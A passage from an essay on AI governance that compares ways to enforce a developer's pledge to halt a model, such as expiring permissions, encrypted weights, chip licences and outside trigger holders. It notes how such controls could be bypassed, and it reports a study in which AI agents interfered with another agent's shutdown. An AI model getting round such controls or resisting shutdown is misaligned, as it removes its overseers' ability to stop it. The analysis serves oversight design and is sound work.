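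The most important addition for a suspension pledge is threshold cryptography, which lets the holders use their shares to sign or decrypt something without ever assembling the key. In simple secret sharing, whoever combines enough shares learns the key and no longer needs the holders. If the developer's server combined them, it could start the model at any time during the halt. The developer could also do this if it had created the key, so the holders should generate it jointly.

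#### What approval cannot control

Requiring approval to start a model does not stop copies that are already running. They continue until a crash, an update or a power cut forces a restart, and a developer that expected a halt could postpone updates. The approvers also depend on the developer to tell them which model it wants to start. A developer could report the suspended model as a different one, or switch off an old model and claim it was the suspended one. A fingerprint of the weights helps only if software outside the developer's control computes it.

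### A permission that expires

An expiring permission also controls copies that are already running. The holder signs a short message allowing the model to run until a stated time. Each server checks the message and stops answering requests at that time unless a new message has arrived. The holder halts the model by not signing a new message.

Under a host contract, a developer earns $2.5 million for every extra hour it delays the holder with meetings or lawsuits, whereas under an expiring permission it loses that amount for every hour after the permission ends. The holder also needs less courage, because it can stop the system by doing nothing. The developer could still ask a judge to order a renewal, so the contract should say that the holder has no duty to renew after the trigger event.

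The parties have to choose how long each permission lasts and how often the holder renews it. Suppose it lasts 24 hours and the holder renews it every six. If the holder stops renewing as soon as the trigger event is reported, the last server stops running the model within 24 hours, the deadline in the sample clause. If the holder's own systems fail, at least 18 hours remain to repair them before the model stops. A one-hour permission would make the halt faster, but a short network fault could then interrupt the service.

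Those interruptions would also hurt customers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses could lose workflows overnight if a model became unavailable. Splitting the key among several holders makes accidental halts rarer. If a single holder fails to renew on 1% of days and the model stops for each of those days, the invented developer would expect to lose 3.65 days a year, or $219 million. If any two of three holders could renew, the model would stop only when at least two failed on the same day. Assuming the holders fail independently, the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The expected loss would fall to $6.5 million a year, or about one lost day every nine years.

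That calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. Three holders that keep their keys with the same cloud company could all fail at once.

Cloud services already issue passwords that expire after an hour or so, and a software team could probably build a basic version of this design in weeks. But no leading AI developer appears to have let an outsider control the renewals for its main model.

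The check runs on the developer's own servers, which is the design's weak point. An administrator who can edit the server software can remove the check, and one who controls the server's clock can set it back. The holder could ask for records of every software change, but would then be relying again on detecting tampering rather than preventing it.

The administrator may also be an AI agent. In a September 2026 study described by Financial Express, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether AI agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, against 8.4% in control experiments. The tests took place in controlled environments and do not show that agents would resist a real shutdown. Still, a developer that lets agents manage its servers should not let them change the part that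 checks permissions.

### Weights that only the holder can unlock

Encrypting the weights makes the permission harder to bypass, because an administrator who removes the check still has only an unreadable file. The process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and deletes every readable copy.
2. The trigger holder keeps the key, or three holders keep shares of it, in tamper-resistant devices.
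3. When a server starts, its chips send the holder a signed report of the software they have loaded.
4. If the report matches the approved software, the holder sends the key into a protected part of the chips' memory, which the developer's staff cannot read.
5. The chips decrypt the weights there and run the model.
6. After the trigger event, the holder sends no more keys.

Servers that already have the key would keep running after step 6, so the approved software has to erase the key and the readable weights when its time-limited permission expires. The halt therefore takes as long as the permission lasts.

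Parts of this design exist. Cloud companies sell services that let customers keep their encryption keys outside the cloud, and Nvidia's H100 chip has protected memory. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the protection did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which the largest models need, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. It also notes that researchers repeatedly found ways into SGX, a protected-memory feature of Intel processors. A developer adopting the full design in 2026 would probably have to accept slower service and some untested engineering.

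Giving a third party the only key creates a new risk for the developer. If the holder loses the key, nobody can ever read the encrypted copy again, and the hypothetical developer loses a model that earns $60 million a day. Splitting the key among three holders reduces this risk, since any two of them can still unlock the weights. A thief would need the encrypted file as well as the key. The developer's own staff already have the file, so a leak of the key to them would matter most.

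An honest developer has a good reason to keep an unencrypted copy of the weights in case the key holders fail, but that copy would defeat the design by letting the developer run the model without them. The developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every such copy, because it had the unencrypted weights during training and copying a file leaves no mark on the original. A better arrangement would be to give a sealed backup of the key to another custodian and agree beforehand on when that custodian could open it.

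For future models, the developer could encrypt the weights from the first day of training and do all later work on protected machines. This would leave far fewer chances to copy the weights, but it requires the same protection across many chips. For a model that already exists, the holder has to rely largely on access records and statements from the developer's staff to judge whether other copies exist.

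### Licences enforced by the chips

In the strongest design, the chips themselves need permission to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this design, called offline licensing. A licence is a temporary password that unlocks a chip for a set amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. The chip checks the licence itself, so it does not need a constant internet connection.

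#### A version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that might run on existing chips after an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip checks the licence signature, confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and adds the cycles to its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for a new licence.

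Counting cycles avoids the need for a trustworthy clock. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in a little under seven days, so a halt could take that long. An owner could also save licences for later, and fourteen would keep such a chip running through the whole 90 days. Petrie proposes making owners prove, with a signed report from the chip, that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

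Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, although it was unclear whether the chip had enough secure memory to record used licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international pause mechanism, describes the same firmware approach as quick to introduce but vulnerable to tampering by actors with large resources, a group that includes large AI developers.

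#### Switches built into the chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. It generates and sends out a random number, and the licence holder signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation and returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Every number is new, so a licence works only once.

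Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging neighboring operations. The circuits contain only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so opening up a chip reveals no secret.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the holder has time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, carry licences to the site on a storage device. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good, so the keys need backups in several places. Anyone who stole the keys could license chips without limit. The maker fixes the public key in the circuitry, so it could not replace the key after a theft. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to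 sign together.

#### Why chip licences fit a pledge poorly

Chip licences would be slow to arrive, because hardware designs take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips will stay in use for much of that time. A developer that kept some could run its halted model on them.

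US law does not yet require AI chips to have an off switch that a third party could control. The Chip Security Act would make chip makers track the location of advanced processors, but it would not let anyone disable them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described the Act in December 2026 as a proposal that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips and covers more than 100,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and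 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A trigger holder would need that kind of inventory, but would also need a way to disable the chips.

The licences were also meant for a different problem. They stop a chip whichever model it is running, so the pledged model would again need separate machines. A developer could also misreport which model the unlicensed chips were running and move the halted model to chips with valid licences. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) outlines a narrower licence that specifies a model, a work budget and a period of validity. But the chip would then have to recognise the model, which depends on the unfinished work on signed reports.

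Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, but secret internal use would need far fewer. Slowing the chips down would not be enough either. One design cuts them to 1% of normal performance when the licence expires, so a developer with 100,000 such chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 running at full speed.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known lock of this kind is the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code. In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, some loaded on allied aircraft. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces. Because the American command kept the codes, an ally or a rogue officer could then have a weapon without being able to fire it.

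Engineers built the locks deep into the weapons, so that a thief would have to take a weapon apart to bypass them, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. This supports building the switch into components the model needs to run, as the encryption and chip designs do, rather than into a separate program that an administrator can delete.

The nuclear case also shows why operators resist a lock that stops them when the holder is silent. For decades the US Navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles, partly because a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could not have received the codes. A lock is also useless if the people it restrains control the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

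The comparison fails in several ways. Guards can search for a stolen bomb, but a developer can secretly copy its weights and leave the originals in place. A bomb is supposed to stay unused, so locking it in peacetime causes little loss, whereas each day that the invented developer's model was locked by mistake would cost $60 million. The United States designed the locks, owned the weapons, kept the codes and used the locks to restrain others. A pledging developer would lock itself out of its own product, using machinery that its own engineers would mostly build and maintain.

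### Why ordinary software escrow does the opposite

Companies already place software with third parties so that a product can keep running if its supplier fails. In this arrangement, called software escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A trigger holder serves the opposite purpose, stopping a product whose supplier is doing well.

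Escrow for a customer can conflict with the suspension pledge. If the invented developer has deposited its model's weights for the benefit of a large customer, the pledge must cover the escrow agent's copy. The escrow contract may also release that copy when the developer "ceases to provide the service", and a 90-day halt could meet that condition. The customer would then receive the weights during the suspension and could run them. To prevent this, the developer should exclude halts under the pledge from the release conditions and deposit only an encrypted copy that still needs the trigger holder's key.

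## Who could hold the off switch

Every design for an outside off switch needs a person or organisation to send the notice, sign the renewals or keep the key. When the trigger event occurs, this trigger holder has to stop a product that earns $60 million a day while the company that owns it argues against stopping.

The trigger holder could be the sample pledge's Tester or a separate party that acts on the Tester's report. A separate holder needs no expertise in biology or AI, but a timid Tester will never give it a reason to act.

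### Five tests for a trigger holder

1. The holder can see the facts. It learns of the trigger event without waiting for the developer to report it, and it can find out whether the model has stopped.
2. It can act in time. The developer profits from every hour of delay, and a dangerous model may do harm in the meantime.
3. It does not lose by acting. A holder whose income falls when the model stops has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing.
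4. Nobody can easily buy or coerce it. One day's delay is worth $60 million to the developer, so a holder with a small budget is easy to influence, even if nobody ever offers a bribe.
5. It answers for its mistakes. If it halts the model without cause, or fails to halt it, someone can make it explain itself and perhaps pay.

These tests conflict. The parties close enough to see the facts usually work for the developer or sell to it. A holder that is liable for every mistake will hesitate to act, and one that is liable for none may be careless.

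### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of who stops AI systems in practice. In 241 of the 1,213 incidents Perez analyzed, someone or something interrupted the system. Companies or other private bodies withdrew it in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut it off in 34 cases, and a built-in technical stop worked in 32.

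Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. Perez judged that in 340 of these, someone had the means to stop it and did not use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. The four-in-five share of legal gaps that Financial Express reported applies only to these 632. For AI agents, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to five.

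Perez's method is limited by its source, a public database of reported harms, which would rarely include a halt that quietly prevented harm. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified each incident separately. They agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements mostly by fixed rules. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. His rules counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share.

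The broad pattern held when he kept only the incidents on which both models agreed. Private withdrawals were the most common kind of stop, but that offers little reassurance about suspension pledges, which are meant for cases where the developer would rather not withdraw its model.

### Auditors

Auditors are the obvious candidates because their job is to examine companies. But the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor, and an experiment in India measured how much damage this arrangement can do.

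The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories there over two years. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to recheck some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

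Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was over the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

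If a Tester were as lenient as the ordinary Gujarat auditors, it would report roughly one in eight trigger events (7 divided by 59). The expected cost of the invented developer's pledge would fall from $270 million to about $32 million, and the pledge would give the public almost no protection. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But the factories' auditors had professional reputations to protect, as AI evaluators do, and this did not keep their reports honest.

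#### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow.

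The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from such access, but the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test, supports its argument.

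The first arrangements fell short of what Amodei had described. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

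OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A suspension pledge may last for years, so evaluators on short projects like these would usually have left before the trigger event came.

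Access to staff is also limited. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

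Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, a trigger holder that depends on insiders to report secret use of a halted model would hear less if other staff came to believe the same thing.

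#### What auditors may do besides report

Evaluators do not always control even what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of full reports but did redact confidential information.

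Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, gives no one new power to halt an AI system. Perez counts four layers of oversight in it, three of them inside the company (controls, a team and a committee of the board) and the fourth an independent auditor or evaluator from outside, but found nothing about stopping an AI system. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the Accord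 is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord.

None of these published accounts describes an evaluator with the right to stop a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence companies' decisions. A developer could attach consequences to the findings by contract. Financial auditors cannot close a company, but they can refuse to sign off on its financial statements, and lenders and stock exchanges require that sign-off. Similarly, an AI evaluator's refusal to renew a certificate could trigger the release of part of a bond or require a cloud host to stop serving the model.

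In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A natural model would be a pool like the one in Gujarat, with developers paying in and someone else choosing the auditor.

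Auditors with more independence still could not see everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say neither of the top two is feasible yet.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud company can quickly switch off the servers it runs, and it can see which customers are using them and whether the machines are busy. But it has no special knowledge of whether the trigger event has happened.

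Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, shows how quickly a host can act. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services told Parler it would suspend its account at the end of the next day, citing 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned in mid-February with another host.

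Amazon needed about a day to suspend Parler, and the court let the suspension stand while the case continued. But it kept Parler offline only until the company found a new host, about five weeks later. Leading AI developers would find a host harder to replace because they need far more specialised computing power than a social network does, but many already use more than one.

Parler was also a minor customer, whereas AI developers are among cloud companies' largest. The hosts also own parts of them. By late 2024 Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. Court filings showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. Later funding rounds will have changed these shares. If a host owned 15% of the invented developer, it would bear $810 million of the $5.4 billion cost of a 90-day halt.

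The effect of a halt on a host's sales is less obvious. A large part of Anthropic's computing contracts cannot be cancelled, so its hosts would still collect much of their money while the chips stood idle. A short halt might cost a host little in rent, but a long one could threaten the developer's solvency and years of future payments. Hosts also resell AI models to their own customers, who would complain about a halt. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop competing models, so they could also gain from stopping a rival.

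Governments can also pressure hosts. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman contacted the company. Amazon said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that a government inquiry was the reason. Outsiders could not tell whether that was true. They would have the same difficulty judging why a host halted an AI model, or declined to, after a call from an official.

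Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent. The forty legal and voluntary instruments he surveyed leave out three of them: the servers on which the agent or model runs, the chips beneath them and the power supply. So a host's duty to halt an agent would have to come from a contract.

The safest role for a host is to carry out someone else's decision, under the kind of three-way contract described earlier. The host then has little discretion for the developer or a government to influence. If a customer is angry, the host can also point out that the customer agreed in advance that it must carry out the decision.

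### Insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s. Standard American equipment breakdown policies let the insurer's representative suspend coverage immediately, by written notice, for any machine found in a dangerous condition. The owner can still run the machine, but doing so uninsured may breach a loan agreement or a safety law.

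Suspending its insurance would not by itself stop the invented developer, which earns enough in nine days to cover a $500 million loss. The suspension would have more effect if large customers, lenders or the cloud host had agreed to stop dealing with the developer whenever its insurance lapsed.

An insurer also has a weaker incentive to halt the model than it first appears. Suppose it sells the developer $500 million of cover for $50 million a year. After the trigger event, it estimates a 1% chance that the model will cause a disaster in the next 90 days. Halting the model would save the insurer an expected $5 million in claims, but it might lose the $50 million a year the developer pays. The disaster might do $50 billion of damage, but the insurer would pay only the first $500 million. An insurer will therefore act too late in the cases that matter most, unless its cover is very large or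 it expects to lose the customer anyway.

An insurer could also order a halt too readily. If it has already collected its premium and the developer cannot switch to another insurer, the insurer gains from even a small reduction in risk, while the developer bears the cost of the halt. An insurer that also covered the developer's lost earnings from a false alarm would weigh those losses against the reduction in risk.

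Insurers do well on the fifth test, because regulators supervise their finances and they can afford to pay for mistakes. But it is doubtful that enough of them want the business. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

### Public agencies

Governments have the clearest authority to stop a dangerous product, and they do not normally depend on one company for income. This authority can work without a law designed for the purpose, as it did in June 2026, when an order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

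The government acted quickly. Its order came on 12 June, three days after Fable's public release, and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. But although the order was about foreign nationals, it ended access for everyone, so a government can stop much more than it intends to.

Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding beyond the bypass of the safeguards. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated, though Perez classes it as an export-control measure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

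Review of the order was also weak, since Perez's account includes no independent body that decided whether it had been justified. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. If the hypothetical developer had lost its model for those 19 days, it would have forgone $1.14 billion.

OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, though under protest. Perez notes that this rested on voluntary agreements. Officials may have more influence over AI companies than their legal powers suggest, and they can use it without giving reasons that a court could examine.

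#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

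The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
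- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had done so. The department would then check compliance by audit, remote data or inspection.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The hypothetical developer would lose $420 million before receiving an answer if it used its full 48 hours and the Secretary took all five days. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order and sets no end date for orders.

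A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is too little to deter the hypothetical developer, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, and managers would probably fear a court order more than the fine.

The bill fits a suspension pledge poorly in other ways. The government would not hold the switch itself, because the developer would have to carry out the order. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, during which the invented developer would earn $900 million. The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, so the Secretary could not act solely on a finding by the Tester that the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether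 the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and AP reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

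A required kill switch has support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, backed one alongside Lieu in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, disagrees with them about who should control it. He said that no government should be in charge and that the companies should hold the switch, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports. His position guards against political abuse but leaves a pledging developer free to ignore its promise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a middle course when he asked whether companies should have to keep a switch that a third party can verify, as Rai reports in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*.

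#### What agencies can see, and when they act

Laws elsewhere give public bodies more explicit powers. Perez found binding provisions in seven instruments, from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam, but only three provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's law lets state agencies require a temporary suspension when necessary. In South Korea, any central agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse.

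In the EU, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the invented developer had revenue of $120 million a day, 3% would be $1.3 billion, or about 22 days of its earnings from the model.

Agencies often have trouble verifying that their orders have been obeyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. Perez notes that the order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted them. An agency would have the same trouble verifying a suspension unless it had inspectors or access to the host's records.

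Regulators can also hesitate. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration at first maintained that it was safe to fly, then grounded it on 13 March. Boeing is a major American exporter, and AI developers may be too. Three days is fast for a government agency, and the FAA acted on preliminary evidence, but most other large aviation authorities had already grounded the aircraft.

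### Mixed panels

A panel can combine candidates with different weaknesses. A panel for the invented pledge might consist of a technical evaluator, a retired judge and someone nominated by a public agency. A pool would pay them for fixed terms, and each would have a deputy.

Suppose each member wrongly votes to halt in 5% of reviews where the trigger event has not happened, and wrongly votes against a halt in 20% of reviews where it has. If their mistakes are independent, the group's error rates depend heavily on the voting rule.

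| Votes needed to halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of missing a real trigger event |
|---|---|---|
| Single holder, no panel | 5% | 20% |
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

A panel that needs two votes out of three improves on a single holder in both respects, and the developer also has to influence two people instead of one. But the members may not err independently, since they will often read the same report and hear the same arguments from the developer. If the developer could mislead all three at once in one case in ten, the panel would miss about 19% of real events, which is only slightly better than a single holder.

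The members therefore need separate sources of information. The evaluator could work inside the company, the agency's nominee could receive the host's records, and whistleblowers could contact the judge without going through the developer.

Panels also take time to meet. A pledge could let any member order a 72-hour halt and require two votes to continue it. A needless three-day halt would cost the hypothetical developer $180 million. With the error rates above, each review of a false alert would have a 14.3% chance of causing one, for an average cost of about $26 million. Some developers would find that too expensive and could shorten the first halt to 24 hours.

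| Candidate | Sees the facts | Acts in time | Loses by acting | Open to purchase or coercion | Answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Well, if the developer grants access | Quickly with a key, slowly if they can only publish | Yes, if the developer chooses or pays them | Yes, through fees, access and future work | Little, because most are small |
| Cloud hosts | See usage well, but not the trigger event | Within hours | Yes, through shares, sales and resale | Yes, by large customers and governments | By contract, usually up to a low limit |
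| Insurers | Only through inspections | Can end cover at once, but the model runs on | Yes, if the customer leaves | Somewhat, to keep the customer | Well, as they have money and a regulator |
| Public agencies | Poorly without inspectors | In hours if they choose, in weeks if they hold hearings | Little money, some political cost | Hard to bribe, open to political pressure | Through courts and legislatures, slowly |
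| Mixed panels | As well as their sources allow | Within a day if members are on call | Little, if a pool pays them | Harder, since two must agree | Through removal, though members can blame one another |

No candidate passes every test. For a private pledge, the most promising arrangement is probably a mixed panel that makes the decision, a cloud host that carries it out, and a technical permission that expires if neither acts.

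### Holders who hesitate

Perez's 340 unused stops suggest that holding a switch does not guarantee using it. He also describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Stopping a model that earns $60 million a day is a much harder decision than pressing a button that anyone may press and that is generally safe to use.

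A simple calculation shows why a careful holder might wait. Let p be the probability, in the holder's judgement, that the trigger event has happened. Let A be what the holder would lose by halting the model wrongly, and B what it would lose by wrongly leaving it on. The holder does better by acting when:

p × B > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A / (A + B)

Suppose the holder would owe the developer one day's earnings, $60 million, for a wrongful halt, but would suffer only $5 million in reputational damage if it missed a real event. It should then wait until it is 92% sure the event is real (60 divided by 65). Few findings about a model's dangerous abilities will be that certain on the first day.

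Legal protection lowers A. The developer can waive in advance any claim for lost earnings against a holder that acts in good faith, and agree to pay the holder's legal costs. If a wrongful halt then costs the holder only $2 million in lost work, the threshold falls to 29%. But the developer can waive only its own claims, and its customers might still sue the holder, so it should also promise to cover the holder's losses from those lawsuits.

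A duty to act raises B. The contract could require the holder to halt the model within a fixed time after a qualifying report, and charge the holder $15 million if it fails. The threshold then drops to 9% (2 divided by 22), which may be too low, because the holder would halt the model on weak evidence to protect itself. If the parties want the holder to act once the event is more likely than not, they should make A and B equal.

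American child-protection law combines the two remedies. State laws require teachers, doctors and others to report suspected abuse, generally protect them from lawsuits if they report in good faith, and in most states punish them for staying silent. Critics say this produces many unfounded reports. A suspension pledge could have the same problem, and each false alarm would be much harder to put right.

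Written instructions can help even without a penalty. A holder that knows in advance which report counts as the trigger, whom to call and what to sign has less to decide on the day. A yearly rehearsal on a test server would reveal lost passwords and get the holder used to the idea of pressing the button.

### Holders who abuse the power

A holder could also halt the model without cause, perhaps to get a higher fee, help a competitor, make a political point, or profit from a fall in the developer's share price. A single person with the key could demand money to renew a permission, and the developer would save money by paying any sum below $60 million a day.

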